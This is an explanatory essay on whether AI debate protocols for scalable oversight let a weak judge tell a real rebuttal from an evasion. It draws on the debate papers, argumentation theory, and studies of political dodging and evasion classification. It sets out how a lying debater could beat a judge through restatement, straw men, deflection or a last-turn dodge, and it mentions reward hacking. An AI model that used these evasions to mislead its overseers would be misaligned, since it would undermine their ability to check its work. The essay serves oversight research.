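# Can debate protocols tell a real rebuttal from an evasion?

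## How debate is used to oversee AI, and where replies to objections come in

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge. The judge is a person or another AI model that is weaker than the debaters or knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. This gives each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which may help the judge reach the right verdict even when the judge would have missed those mistakes alone. Researchers class debate under scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

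Developers usually train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. In a debate, an opponent who knows as much as the speaker could supply the scrutiny that the rater lacks. But when the opponent raises a sound objection, the speaker gets to reply. It may answer the objection, accept it, repeat itself or change the subject, and a judge who could not check the original answer may have trouble telling which of these happened.

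### The game and its central assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, sets out the basic game. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its chance of winning. After training, users need only the opening answer.

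In this version, the agents choose which answers to defend, and both may defend the same one. They must be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose to ensure this through self-play, in which one model plays both debaters.

The case for debate rests on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

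Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward Bali until Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. If Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks, he has met the objection, and Alice must find something wrong with his answer. But suppose Alice had responded to Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii. Irving and colleagues hold that she should lose, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska and a well-trained debater would have opened with its best answer.

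This strict rule keeps debates short. Strong players follow one line through the tree of possible arguments, and one exposed flaw decides the game even if the loser made several other points. Irving and colleagues note that human judges may not follow the rule. A judge who hears one moving argument and one weak one may still believe the moving one after the opponent shows that the weak one is misleading. They also note that the rule fits badly when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence, and suggest that debaters then state their confidence in each piece, so that only overconfidence counts as a flaw.

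### Why a refutation has to survive the reply

The theoretical support for debate comes from games in which neither player can evade a challenge. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some large number $x$, written $\pi(x)$. Alice states $\pi(x)$ and $\pi(x/2)$. Those two figures fix how many primes she claims for each half of the range, so if her total is false, her count for at least one half is false. Bob names a half with a false count. Alice must then give the count up to its midpoint, Bob again picks out a false part, and they continue until the disputed interval contains a single number. The judge tests that number for primality and otherwise only adds and subtracts. A range of $2^n$ numbers takes about $n$ halvings, whereas checking every number would take $2^n$ tests.

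Alice can reply only with a number in this game. She cannot complain that Bob has misunderstood her or ask the judge to consider the broader picture.

The general result has the same character. Let $H$ be the judge, now a fast algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input), which returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. In a debate of two statements about a question $q$, Alice can win if

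$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has some statement $x$ that no statement $y$ of Bob's can defeat. Every further turn adds a quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, one can choose a fast judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. A fast judge who only checks a single agent's answer reaches no further than the smaller class NP.

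The theorem lets the designer choose the judge. With a human judge, or a language model, the designer has to take what there is. Now give Alice a third statement, $z$, so that she wins if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\; H(q,x,y,z)=1,$$

and suppose that $x$ is false and that Bob has a correct refutation. If Alice can always find some $z$ that leaves the refutation untouched and still brings the judge back to her side, then the formula holds for a false $x$, and lying is optimal play. Bob did nothing wrong. He may have found the refutation without effort. So the central assumption contains two conditions: the honest debater must be able to refute the lie, and the refutation must still count with the judge after the liar has spoken again.

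The one experiment in the 2018 paper involves no words, but it gives some idea of how much a liar gains from being able to change its claim. Two programs, one honest and one lying, see an image of a handwritten digit and together reveal six of its pixels to a judge program. Given six random pixels instead, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit before play began. It won 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, which let the liar switch to whichever false digit the earlier pixels happened to favour.

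Later statements of the assumption make the second condition more explicit. Michael and colleagues take it to mean that winning strategies must inform the judge, and that strategies such as confusing the judge or prolonging the debate indefinitely must not win. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that debate works only if an honest debater can efficiently counter bad-faith arguments.

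### Where the reply comes in each format

Experimenters have mostly changed the game in ways that affect replies. The most common change is to assign the sides. Michael and colleagues gave two human debaters a short story that the judge had not read, along with a question about it and two possible answers. They randomly assigned one answer to each debater. The debaters wrote their openings simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Then the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns until the judge chose to stop. Replies to objections therefore begin in the second round, and a judge who stops after the openings never sees one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also assigns opposing answers, but fixes the number of rounds in advance.

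In reports of experiments that assign debaters their sides, "the dishonest debater" usually means the one with the wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) objects that lying requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. A model told to defend a wrong answer may believe that answer.

Michael and colleagues also softened the judging rule. Their judges tried to pick the right answer and were not told to punish every exposed lie as hard as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes too. An unanswered objection is therefore one piece of evidence for the judge to weigh, whereas in the 2018 game it would have decided the debate.

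In proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and a second assesses or attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, train a model on mathematics problems in several such arrangements, with a weaker model as judge. In the AB arrangement, Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge votes. ABA adds a turn for Alice to rebut the critique before the vote. The judge votes eight times, Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes she wins, and Bob receives $1-r$. The judge is instructed to rule on whether Alice's final answer is correct, whatever the quality of her reasoning.

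In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. The proposer gives an answer and the critic gives a verdict on it. Both sides then speak simultaneously in two rounds, and neither may change position.

In any of these formats, a debater can use a "rebuttal turn" to say anything, whether or not it answers the other side. The position of the turn also matters. Alice has the last word in ABA, and in the format of Elasky and colleagues neither side can respond to what the other says in the second round. If a debater dodges an objection in the final speech, the opponent can't point that out, and the judge has to notice it unaided.

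Consultancy is the usual comparison condition. One AI system, or one person standing in for it, argues for an answer and has no opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the consultant between speeches. Only the judge can raise an objection or point out that the consultant failed to answer it. Elasky and colleagues use an open form, in which the model argues for the answer it produced, and they leave out the judge's questions, so the consultant faces no objections. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the judge's position in consultancy to that of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

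### One objection and five replies

A small dispute shows the judge's task. Alice claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, because there are 3 "between 0 and 5" and 2 "between 5 and 10". Bob objects that she has counted the number 5 twice, at the end of the first interval and at the start of the second. He is right, because there are only 4 primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Here are five things Alice might say next.

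| Kind of reply | Alice's words | Does it meet the objection? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | "I counted nothing twice. My first interval stops short of 5 and contains 1, 2 and 3. My second contains 5 and 7." | Yes | No: 1 is not a prime |
| Concession with repair | "Bob is right, I put 5 in both intervals. The second should contain only 7, so the total is 4." | Yes | Yes |
| Restatement | "There are 3 primes between 0 and 5 and 2 between 5 and 10, and 3 plus 2 is 5." | No | Yes, if both intervals include 5 |
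| Evasion | "Splitting a range and adding up the parts is a sound way to count, and Bob has not named one number on my lists that isn't prime." | No | Yes, taken by itself |
| Request for clarification | "Does Bob mean that both my intervals include 5, or that I listed some number twice inside one of them?" | Not yet | It is a question, so neither |

A reply is responsive if accepting it would change whether the objection stands. The rebuttal is false, but it passes this test because Bob's complaint about double counting would no longer stand if the first interval held 1, 2 and 3 and all three were prime. The restatement and the evasion fail the test, even though they contain few factual errors. Splitting a range works if the parts don't overlap, but Bob's objection is about whether they do.

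So a judge who checks only whether Alice's reply is true will mark down the rebuttal and accept the evasion, while one who checks only whether she dealt with Bob's point will accept a falsehood. Alice could also combine the argument's two faults in a concession: "Granted, I counted 5 twice, but I forgot 9, so the total is still 5." Here she accepts the objection but repairs the count with a number divisible by 3.

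An unmet objection also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Suppose Alice says 4 and lists 2, 3, 5 and 7, Bob objects that she left out 9, and she only reads out her list again. Her reply is a restatement, but her answer is correct, and she should win under the instructions that Kenton and colleagues give their judge.

A responsive reply narrows the dispute, even if it is false. After the rebuttal, Bob can drop double counting and object that 1 is not a prime, which the judge can look up. After the evasive restatement, he can only repeat his objection. A judge can also often tell whether a reply is responsive without knowing the answer. Someone who has forgotten whether 1 counts as a prime can still notice that the rebuttal specifies where 5 belongs and that the evasion never mentions 5. This is harder with less familiar material, because the judge has to understand the objection before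 seeing that a reply doesn't address it.

We would want an honest debater that had made a mistake to concede, but the scoring discourages this. If Alice has claimed 5 and then agrees to 4, she loses in the 2018 zero-sum game, in a debate with assigned sides, and in the ABA format. Each of the other replies at least leaves her a chance with the judge.

Alice may ask Bob which overlap he means because she doesn't know or because she is stalling, and the judge can't tell which from her words alone. If Bob explains and she then answers him, her question was honest enough. If the format ends the debate with her question, the judge can't see whether she would have answered.

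## What an objection obliges the other side to do

To tell whether Alice has answered Bob, a judge needs to know what would count as an answer. Philosophers who take a dialogical approach to argument have worked on this. They treat an argument as an exchange and ask what each move allows or obliges the other side to do next. One side is the proponent, who defends a claim, and the other is an opponent or critic, who doubts or disputes it.

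### Four features of an objection

In *The Ways Of Criticism*, Krabbe and van Laar (2010) describe objections by their focus, norm, force and level. They count bare doubts, requests for clarification and personal attacks as objections, as well as objections in the everyday sense.

The *focus* is whatever the critic objects to. Alice's argument about primes has a conclusion (her total), reasons (her counts for the two intervals), and an unstated connection premise, which is that anyone who accepts the reasons should accept the conclusion. Bob's complaint that she counted 5 twice is about this premise, because if both intervals include 5, her counts are correct and her mistake was to add them. So when she repeats the counts, she is defending figures that Bob never disputed. If he had said that there are only two primes between 0 and 5, she could have answered by listing 2, 3 and 5.

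A critic can also focus on a claim's wording, the person making it, or the circumstances. Bob might ask what "between" includes, say that Alice is careless with numbers, or say that it is too late in the debate for new figures.

The *norm* is the standard that the critic appeals to. It may be a rule of reasonable discussion, which is a fallacy to break; a norm of optimality, which separates good moves from merely permissible ones; or an institutional norm, which holds only in a certain setting, such as a court or a debating contest. If Bob says Alice should have listed the primes and skipped the intervals, he is appealing to optimality, and she can agree that a list is clearer and still keep her total. If he says she refuses to defend her count, agreeing would mean admitting that she broke a rule of discussion. If he says her speech is over the word limit, he is appealing to an institutional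 norm, and only the number of words matters.

The *force* (in full, illocutionary force) is the kind of act the critic performs by speaking, such as asking or asserting. Bob commits himself to nothing when he asks why there are 3 primes between 0 and 5. If he asserts that there are only 4 primes up to 10, he makes what Krabbe and van Laar call a strong denial, and he has to defend it if Alice challenges him. Krabbe and van Laar also describe a weak denial, in which Bob says only that he doesn't expect Alice to convince him. He then doesn't have to prove that her total is wrong, but he does have to give some explanation of why he expects her to fail.

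An objection's *level* depends on whether it is part of the discussion or about the discussion. "You are repeating yourself" is about the discussion, so no fact about prime numbers will answer it. Alice has to point to something new in what she said or add something new.

Here are five objections that Bob might raise, with what Alice would have to do about each.

| Bob's words | Kind of objection | What would answer it |
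|---|---|---|
| "Why are there 3 primes between 0 and 5?" | Request for reasons | A reason, such as the list 2, 3, 5 |
| "What does 'between' include?" | Request for clarification | A statement of which end points belong to each interval |
| "There are only 4, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7." | Counterargument | A fault in Bob's list, or acceptance of his total |
| "You put 5 in both intervals." | Claim of a flaw in one step | A showing that 5 is in only one of them or that the overlap doesn't affect the total, or a repair |
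| "You have answered a claim I never made." | Fallacy charge | Bob's own earlier words, if he did make the claim, or an answer to the claim he really made |

The list 2, 3, 5 fully answers the request for reasons but doesn't address the fallacy charge. A judge with only a general impression that Alice "responded with facts" would miss the difference. The judge also can't simply take Bob's word, because the charge may be unfounded.

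Macagno (2013), commenting on a paper by van Laar, makes the strong claim that a move's meaning corresponds to the ways the dialogue can continue after it. A bare "why?" leaves the proponent the widest choice of replies. Asking whether any expert supports the claim leaves fewer, but the proponent may then ask why only an expert's word will do, and the critic must answer. The narrower question helps a judge because fewer replies can pass for an answer to it.

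### The proponent's burden of proof

Krabbe and van Laar take their rules of reasonable discussion from pragma-dialectics, an approach developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. It describes a "critical discussion", an idealised exchange in which two parties try to settle a disagreement on its merits, and lays down ten rules for it. Five of them bear on evasion:

- Neither party may prevent the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one.
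- A party that puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked.
- An attack must concern the standpoint that the other party really put forward.
- A party must defend its standpoint with arguments that bear on it.
- A party whose defence fails must withdraw the standpoint, and if the defence succeeds, the critic must withdraw the doubt.

Alice's evasion in the primes example broke the fourth rule, because Bob had complained about an overlap and she defended the method of splitting a range instead. She also came close to breaking the third rule by speaking as if he had disputed her lists.

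The proponent's duty to defend a claim is called the burden of proof. A critic takes on the same burden by asserting the opposite, but not by merely asking for reasons. When both sides have the burden, the dispute is "mixed", and each must argue for its own claim. A debate with two assigned answers is mixed from the start, while a proposer-critic debate becomes mixed only if the critic makes an opposing claim. If Bob only asks why a step in Alice's solution holds, she would commit the fallacy of shifting the burden of proof by replying that he must prove it doesn't. If he has said that the step is false, she may ask him to show that it is.

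Pragma-dialectics describes how people who want to resolve a disagreement would behave. AI debaters trained to win don't have that aim, and the pragma-dialectical rule that a failed standpoint must be withdrawn conflicts with zero-sum scoring. So a judge can use these rules to recognise a bad reply but can't expect the debaters to follow them unprompted.

### What the critic owes

Van Laar and Krabbe turn to the critic's side in *The burden of criticism* (2011). In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism, because there is no phosphorus in it. Wilma asks whether he is sure. Instead of giving evidence, Bruce asks why she doubts the investigations.

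Van Laar and Krabbe think that this is usually a good move, even though it looks like a dodge. Bruce must still give Wilma evidence about the phosphorus, and he may learn from her answer which evidence would settle the matter. If she has a further test in mind, for instance, he must show that the test is unnecessary or withdraw his claim until someone has carried it out.

Wilma's obligations to him depend on what she doubts. Presumptions are claims that both sides can be taken to accept, because they agreed to at the outset or because the setting implies it. For example, biologists ordinarily presume that life needs phosphorus. A critic may stop accepting a presumption, but van Laar and Krabbe then require more of her, because she is changing the discussion that the other side agreed to enter. They consider three requests that a proponent might make.

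| The proponent asks the critic to | If the critic doubts an ordinary claim | If the critic doubts a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| explain the doubt | Permitted, but the critic may decline | Permitted, and the critic must answer |
| argue for the opposite | Permitted only if the critic has asserted the opposite, and then the critic must answer | The same |
| justify raising the doubt at all | Not permitted | Permitted, and the critic must answer |

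Suppose Bob asks whether Alice is sure that there are 3 primes between 0 and 5. She may ask why he doubts it. He should preferably tell her, but even if he won't, she still has to list them. If he instead questions whether 1 should be excluded from the primes, a convention their whole discussion has relied on, she can ask both what he has in mind and what entitles him to reopen the matter. The philosopher Michael Rescorla would require Bob to explain his challenge but not to prove anything. Van Laar and Krabbe agree that he needn't prove that 1 is a prime, but say he must argue that his challenge is appropriate.

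When an objection is explained, the proponent knows what she has to answer, whereas a bare "I don't believe it" gives her and the judge much less to work with. Suppose Bob's reason is that 5 is in both intervals. To remove it, Alice must show either that 5 is in only one of them or that its being in both is no reason to reject her total. In the earlier example, she tried the second with a faulty concession, admitting the double count but claiming to have forgotten 9.

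In a commentary published with the paper, Marcelo Dascal objects that not every critic can have this duty. In what he calls a dispute, each side wants to win, and a critic who helps the opponent works against that goal. The 2018 debate game is a dispute in this sense. Bob still has some motive to be specific, because his reasons have to persuade the judge, but he has no motive to be specific early. If he has the last turn, he gains by saving his best reason for it, since Alice can't reply. A protocol therefore gets the benefits of explained criticism only if it ensures that the explanation comes while the other side can still respond.

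### Objections that nobody has raised yet

Ralph Johnson, a philosopher of informal logic, gives the arguer a wider duty. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000) he holds that a full argument has two parts. The "illative core" consists of the conclusion and the reasons for it. In the "dialectical tier" the arguer replies to objections, including anticipated ones, and deals with rival positions. Johnson reasons that people argue to persuade others rationally, and do so where others disagree or might, so an arguer who ignores the disagreement has left part of the job undone. *Responding To Objections* (2006) bases a similar duty instead on the idea that an argument invites people to say why they don't accept it, and that whoever issues such an invitation owes them a reply.

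In *Arguing Forever?*, Govier (1997) accepts much of this. She writes that someone arguing against Canada selling a nuclear reactor to China must not only give good reasons but also answer objections to them and discuss the alternatives. Even a valid argument from true premises may not persuade people who doubt the premises. She also cites Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people about questions such as what causes unemployment, in which half couldn't state an objection to their own view. This supports Johnson's wish to make arguers consider objections, but it also suggests that many would do it badly without an opponent's help.

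*Arguers' Obligations* (2002) quotes a strong version of Johnson's principle, under which an arguer has a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to respond to every objection. Govier thinks this is unrealistic. In a 1999 passage that Johnson quotes in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), she argues that it leads to an infinite regress, "a staircase that mounts forever". A reply to an objection is itself an argument. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, where the arguer answers objections, then the reply needs one too, and so do the replies in that tier.

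Alice's rebuttal shows how one objection can lead to another. She says that her first interval contains 1, 2 and 3. Someone may object that 1 isn't a prime. If she defends counting 1 as a prime, someone may object to her definition, and she then has to argue about that.

Johnson replies that he meant the requirement for the paradigm case of an argument, not for every argument. This doesn't help much, because it leaves open which replies to objections are exempt. He also points to a parallel with the illative core, where we can ask for a reason for each premise, and a reason for that reason, yet nobody concludes that giving reasons is impossible. This seems right, but a chain of reasons usually stops at something the audience accepts, so where the replies may stop will also depend on the audience.

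In his remaining reply, Johnson says more exactly what the tier should contain. He proposes that the arguer must state objections accurately, answer them adequately and choose the appropriate ones. His example is John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression. Mill argues that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility, then considers the objection that a government assumes no more infallibility in this than in anything else it does on its own judgement. Mill could have gone wrong by distorting that objection, answering it badly or passing over a more important one. Johnson admits that choosing the appropriate objections takes him into "uncharted territory". Govier suggests that arguers answer the salient ones, and Johnson thinks she is on the right track but that salience needs explaining too. In *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, Aikin (2017) argues that one can defend the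 tier against the main objections by treating it as an epistemic requirement.

In a debate, the opponent does much to determine which objections need an answer. M. Agnès van Rees, another of Johnson's critics, holds that arguers need only deal with the objections that their opponent raises or that they expect the opponent to raise. On that view, the regress ends when the debate runs out of turns. Someone still has to choose among the objections, though, because they take little effort to make. If Bob raises twenty and Alice has room to answer only five, he can truthfully say that she left fifteen unanswered. Either the protocol has to limit how many objections Bob can raise, or the judge has to decide which of the fifteen deserved a reply.

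### When it is reasonable not to answer

Alice can reasonably decline to answer an objection on its own terms, even one that deserves attention, if it is unclear, irrelevant, already answered or based on a false presupposition. Debaters who are avoiding a question give the same reasons, so it matters what she adds to them.

If the objection is *unclear*, she should say what she doesn't understand, preferably by giving the possible readings, as she did when she asked Bob which overlap he meant. *The Ways Of Criticism* notes that if nothing more needs clarifying, the other side may object to the request for clarification and may call it a delaying tactic.

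If the objection is *irrelevant*, she should explain why it wouldn't affect her claim even if it were true. If Bob objects that her method is slow, for example, she can agree and point out that a slow method can still give the correct total. She can't call an objection irrelevant merely because it concerns a small step, since her total may depend on that step, as it does with the double count.

If she has *already answered* it, she should say where. Bob may also have accepted the disputed point earlier. He can sometimes take that back, but van Laar and Krabbe limit this. If Wilma has accepted that the tube contains no phosphorus and that this is a good reason to think it contains no life, she can't ask again why there is no life in it unless she also gives up one of those two points.

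Finally, a question may rest on a *false presupposition*. When Bob asks, "Why did you leave out 9?", he assumes that 9 is prime. Any direct answer would accept that assumption, so Alice should say that 9 is 3 times 3. In the earlier example, she only repeated her correct list when Bob complained about 9, which left unanswered an objection she could have resolved in one sentence. She can reject questions about things she never said on the same ground. Macagno says that a speaker who rejects a move in this way takes the conversation to the meta-level and must give reasons there.

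In each of these cases Alice replaces the original question with a new claim, which Bob can dispute and the judge can check. "I have already dealt with that" is a legitimate refusal if she can point to where she did so, but the same words are an evasion if she never did.

### A test for the judge

A judge can turn all this into a short procedure:

1. State the objection in one sentence. Include the claim or step that it concerns, and whether the critic is asking for something or asserting something.
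2. Suppose that the statements in the reply are true, but ignore any that merely declare that the objection fails.
3. Ask whether the critic could reasonably press the same objection again, unchanged. If not, the reply is responsive.
4. If so, look for a specific ground for declining the objection. If there is one, assess it as a separate claim. If there is none, the objection still stands.

Without the exclusion in the second step, Alice could answer every objection by saying "Bob's objection is mistaken." The judge would suppose this was true, which would defeat the objection.

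The procedure sorts Alice's earlier replies correctly, because Bob could repeat his complaint unchanged after the restatement and the evasion, but not after the rebuttal or the concession. The judge only has to understand the objection to see this.

Sometimes that isn't enough. Suppose Alice is counting the primes up to 1,000 and includes 341. Bob says that 341 is not a prime. She replies that $2^{340}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. This is true, and it sounds like an answer, because every odd prime $p$ passes the same test:

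$$2^{p-1} \equiv 1 \pmod p.$$

Bob could reasonably press his objection again unless the judge also supposes the connection premise that Alice left unstated, that only primes pass the test. That premise would remove his objection if it were true, but it is false because a few numbers that aren't prime also pass. The smallest is 341, which is 11 times 31. Alice's reply still has some value as evidence, since 167 of the 170 numbers from 2 to 1,000 that pass the test are primes.

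No general policy about unstated connections solves the judge's problem. If the judge always assumes a connection, "It is raining" counts as a response to any objection, because the judge can supply a premise such as "rain makes 341 prime". If the judge never assumes one, most ordinary answers fail, because people nearly always leave some step unsaid. A judge who knows some number theory can tell that Alice's missing step is plausible but unreliable, but the judge that debate is meant for may well not know any.

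Another turn would help, because Bob could ask why passing the test shows that 341 is prime, and Alice would have to state the false premise. Bob could also have made his objection more specific by saying that 341 is 11 times 31. The judge could then have multiplied the two numbers and seen that Alice's remark about remainders gave no reason to doubt the result.

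## Ways of not answering, and how well people and programs notice them

A judge can test a reply by asking whether Bob could reasonably raise the same objection again. Replies that don't answer the objection can still be hard to spot because they tend to look like legitimate debating moves. For example, Alice has at least seven ways to avoid answering Bob's complaint about the primes, "You put 5 in both intervals."

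| What Alice does | Her words | Legitimate move it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the objection | "Euclid proved that the primes never run out, so a total of 5 is no surprise." | Offering a new argument for the claim |
| Repeats the claim | "As I showed earlier, 3 primes and 2 primes make 5." | Pointing to an answer already given |
| Answers an easier question | "Yes, 5 is a prime, because only 1 and 5 divide it." | Giving a direct answer |
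| Misstates the objection (a straw man) | "Bob wants me to leave 5 out altogether, but then I would miss a prime." | Restating an objection before answering it |
| Asks a counter-question | "How would Bob have divided the range?" | Asking the critic to explain the doubt |
| Feigns incomprehension | "I'm lost. Both of which intervals?" | Requesting clarification |
| Attacks the critic | "Bob has already miscounted twice today." | Questioning how reliable a source is |

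The judge can check some of these evasions against the transcript, which contains no earlier answer to the double count and shows that Bob never asked Alice to leave 5 out entirely. The attack on Bob is irrelevant because he is pointing to two lists that the judge can read, not asking the judge to take his word. The judge can identify the counter-question and the feigned confusion as evasions only from Alice's next turn.

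A new argument is harder to deal with, because a good one can make an objection irrelevant. If Alice had dropped the intervals and listed every prime up to 10, the double count would no longer have mattered. Her remark about Euclid doesn't do this, since it supports a total of 4 just as well. An answer to an easier question is also hard to catch. "Yes, 5 is a prime" is true, brief and on topic, but Bob never doubted it, and the judge will only notice the problem by remembering exactly what Bob did doubt.

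Alice could also refuse openly. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) separates opting out, as in "No comment", from evasion, which withholds the information less obviously. A spokesperson who says "I've already answered that question several times" is opting out if everyone can tell that the earlier replies didn't answer it. If Alice says this, a judge who remembers the earlier turns will recognize the refusal and know that the objection stands, but a judge who has forgotten them may think that she dealt with it.

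### How often politicians answer

Much of the research on evasion concerns political interviews, including Peter Bull and Kate Mayer's 1993 study, *How not to answer questions in political interviews*. In *Slippery politicians*, Bull, a psychologist at the University of York, codes a response as a reply only if it gives the information that the question asked for, and as a non-reply if it gives none of it. Intermediate responses fall between the two, such as an answer to half of a question or an answer that the politician only implies.

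Bull applied this to 33 televised interviews with four British party leaders: Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock, John Major and Paddy Ashdown. On average they replied to 46% of the questions. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) cites his later review of five studies, in which politicians gave clear answers to 39–46% of questions in television interviews, while non-politicians gave clear answers to 70–89%. The remainder includes partial and implied answers as well as evasions.

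Bull and Will Strawson later listed twelve kinds of non-reply, including most of what Alice does in the table and some that she hasn't tried. One of these is the incomplete reply. If Bob had complained about the number 5 and also asked what "between" meant, she could have defined "between" and stopped there. Another is literalism, taking a question more literally than the speaker intended. Alice might say that she didn't "put" 5 anywhere, because it was between 0 and 10 all along.

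Politicians sometimes practise evasion. *Answers and Evasions* (Clayman, 2001) describes how, during a commercial break, the media adviser to Bill Clinton's running mate told him not to "be afraid to turn their questions", and to respond to a question about abortion by talking about the new direction he and Clinton wanted for the country.

Bull also distinguishes overt evasion, where the speaker openly declines to answer, from covert evasion, where the speaker hides the evasion or doesn't acknowledge it. In *Theresa May–the evasive prime minister*, an article from the University of York, he reports that May evaded covertly as British prime minister. Of her evasive responses, 43% ignored the question without acknowledging it and 26% answered her own modified version of it. Covert evasion is the greater problem for a debate judge, since an open refusal at least makes clear that there is no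 answer.

Bull was looking for non-replies when he coded these interviews, so his figures show how often politicians evade but not how often an ordinary viewer notices.

### When listeners miss a dodge

Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), used a staged political debate to test whether people notice when a speaker evades a question. In their first study, 333 people watched a four-minute clip online. A questioner asked the second speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and he gave the same speech about health care either way. Viewers then had to pick the topic of the question from four options: education, health care, drugs and the War on Terror.

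When 48 other people read the speech without knowing the question, 94% matched it to health care. Yet most viewers who were given no particular instructions forgot that the questioner had asked about drugs. Rogers and Norton tried telling viewers to think about whether they liked the speakers. In a fourth study, with 288 people, they tried keeping the text of the question on screen during the answer.

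| Viewers' situation | Recalled the question after a direct answer | Recalled the question after a dodge |
|---|---|---|
| No particular instruction (first study) | 88% | 39% |
| Told to consider whether they liked the speakers (first study) | 78% | 25% |
| Question not on screen (fourth study) | 85% | 39% |
| Question on screen (fourth study) | 95% | 88% |

Viewers guessing at random among the four topics would choose each one 25% of the time, but the errors weren't random. Of all the viewers in the first study who saw the dodge, 55% chose a wrong topic, including 40% who chose health care. They had apparently remembered the topic of the answer as the topic of the question.

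A third group of viewers in the first study was told to watch whether the speakers answered their questions. After a dodge, 69% of this group recalled the right question, which is much better than 39%, but nearly a third still got it wrong.

Dodges work better when the speaker stays close to the question. In the second study, 243 people listened to an audio version, which included a third condition where the question was about the War on Terror. The speech about health care was so far from that topic that 70% of listeners recalled the question, compared with 54% when the question was about drugs and 82% when it was about health care. Listeners also rated, from 1 to 6, how much they trusted and liked the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed. His average was 3.46 when he answered directly, 3.28 when he dodged the drug question, and 2.75 when he dodged the terror question, and only the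 last was significantly lower.

The third study compared a smooth dodge with an honest answer delivered badly. The speaker who answered the health-care question but paused and said "um" and "uh" throughout was rated 2.78, while the fluent speaker who dodged the question about drugs was rated 3.24. AI debaters seldom hesitate this way, but an honest one may have to give a long, qualified answer where its opponent can give a short, confident answer to a different question. A judge who goes by general impressions could also rate the dodge higher.

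Rogers and Norton treat recalling the question as detecting the dodge, but a viewer could remember that the question was about drugs without noticing that the speech was about something else. Their second study gives some reason to distinguish the two. After the dodge about terror, listeners who recalled the question rated the speaker much lower than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.49). After the dodge about drugs, recall made almost no difference to the ratings (0.08). The listeners who recalled that question may not have noticed the dodge, or they may have noticed and not minded. The fourth study reports only recall, so it doesn't show whether viewers who had the question on screen held the dodge against the speaker.

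Debate judges can usually look back at the objection in a transcript, so forgetting it should be less of a problem. But Alice's evasions are subtler than a switch from drugs to health care. Her reply "Yes, 5 is a prime" stays on topic, so a judge needs the exact objection to see what is wrong with it. Rogers and Norton warn that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which might help a speaker who dodges. Similarly, a caption reading "the number 5" would help Alice, but one reading "You put 5 in both intervals" would not.

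### What programs can recognise

Thomas and colleagues set out to automate the coding of interviews. They collected 287 interviews with US presidents from 2006 to 2023 and used ChatGPT to split multi-part questions into single ones. This produced 3,445 question-answer pairs. Three annotators labelled them, and an expert in political discourse checked the results.

The labels form two levels. A *clear reply* states the requested information explicitly. In a *clear non-reply*, the speaker openly declines to answer, claims ignorance or asks for clarification. An *ambivalent reply* sounds like an answer but allows several interpretations. It may be implicit, too general or partial. It may also be a deflection, which uses the subject to move to a different point, or a dodge, which abandons the question.

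In one example, someone asks, "Have you seen my chocolates?" The reply "The children were in your room this morning" is an implicit answer because it suggests who took them without saying so. The reply "You should not keep your chocolates all around the house" is a deflection.

All three annotators labelled 317 of the pairs, which allowed Thomas and colleagues to measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

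$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 for the three broad labels and 0.48 for the nine detailed ones. The annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (0.97). They disagreed mainly about ambivalent replies. A debate judge faces the same difficulty with a reply that sounds like an answer.

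This dataset became the basis of CLARITY, a 2026 competition in the SemEval series, in which teams test their programs on the same language data. The organisers scored programs by macro-F1. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the program's uses of the label that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the true cases that it found. F1 combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average over all the labels, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

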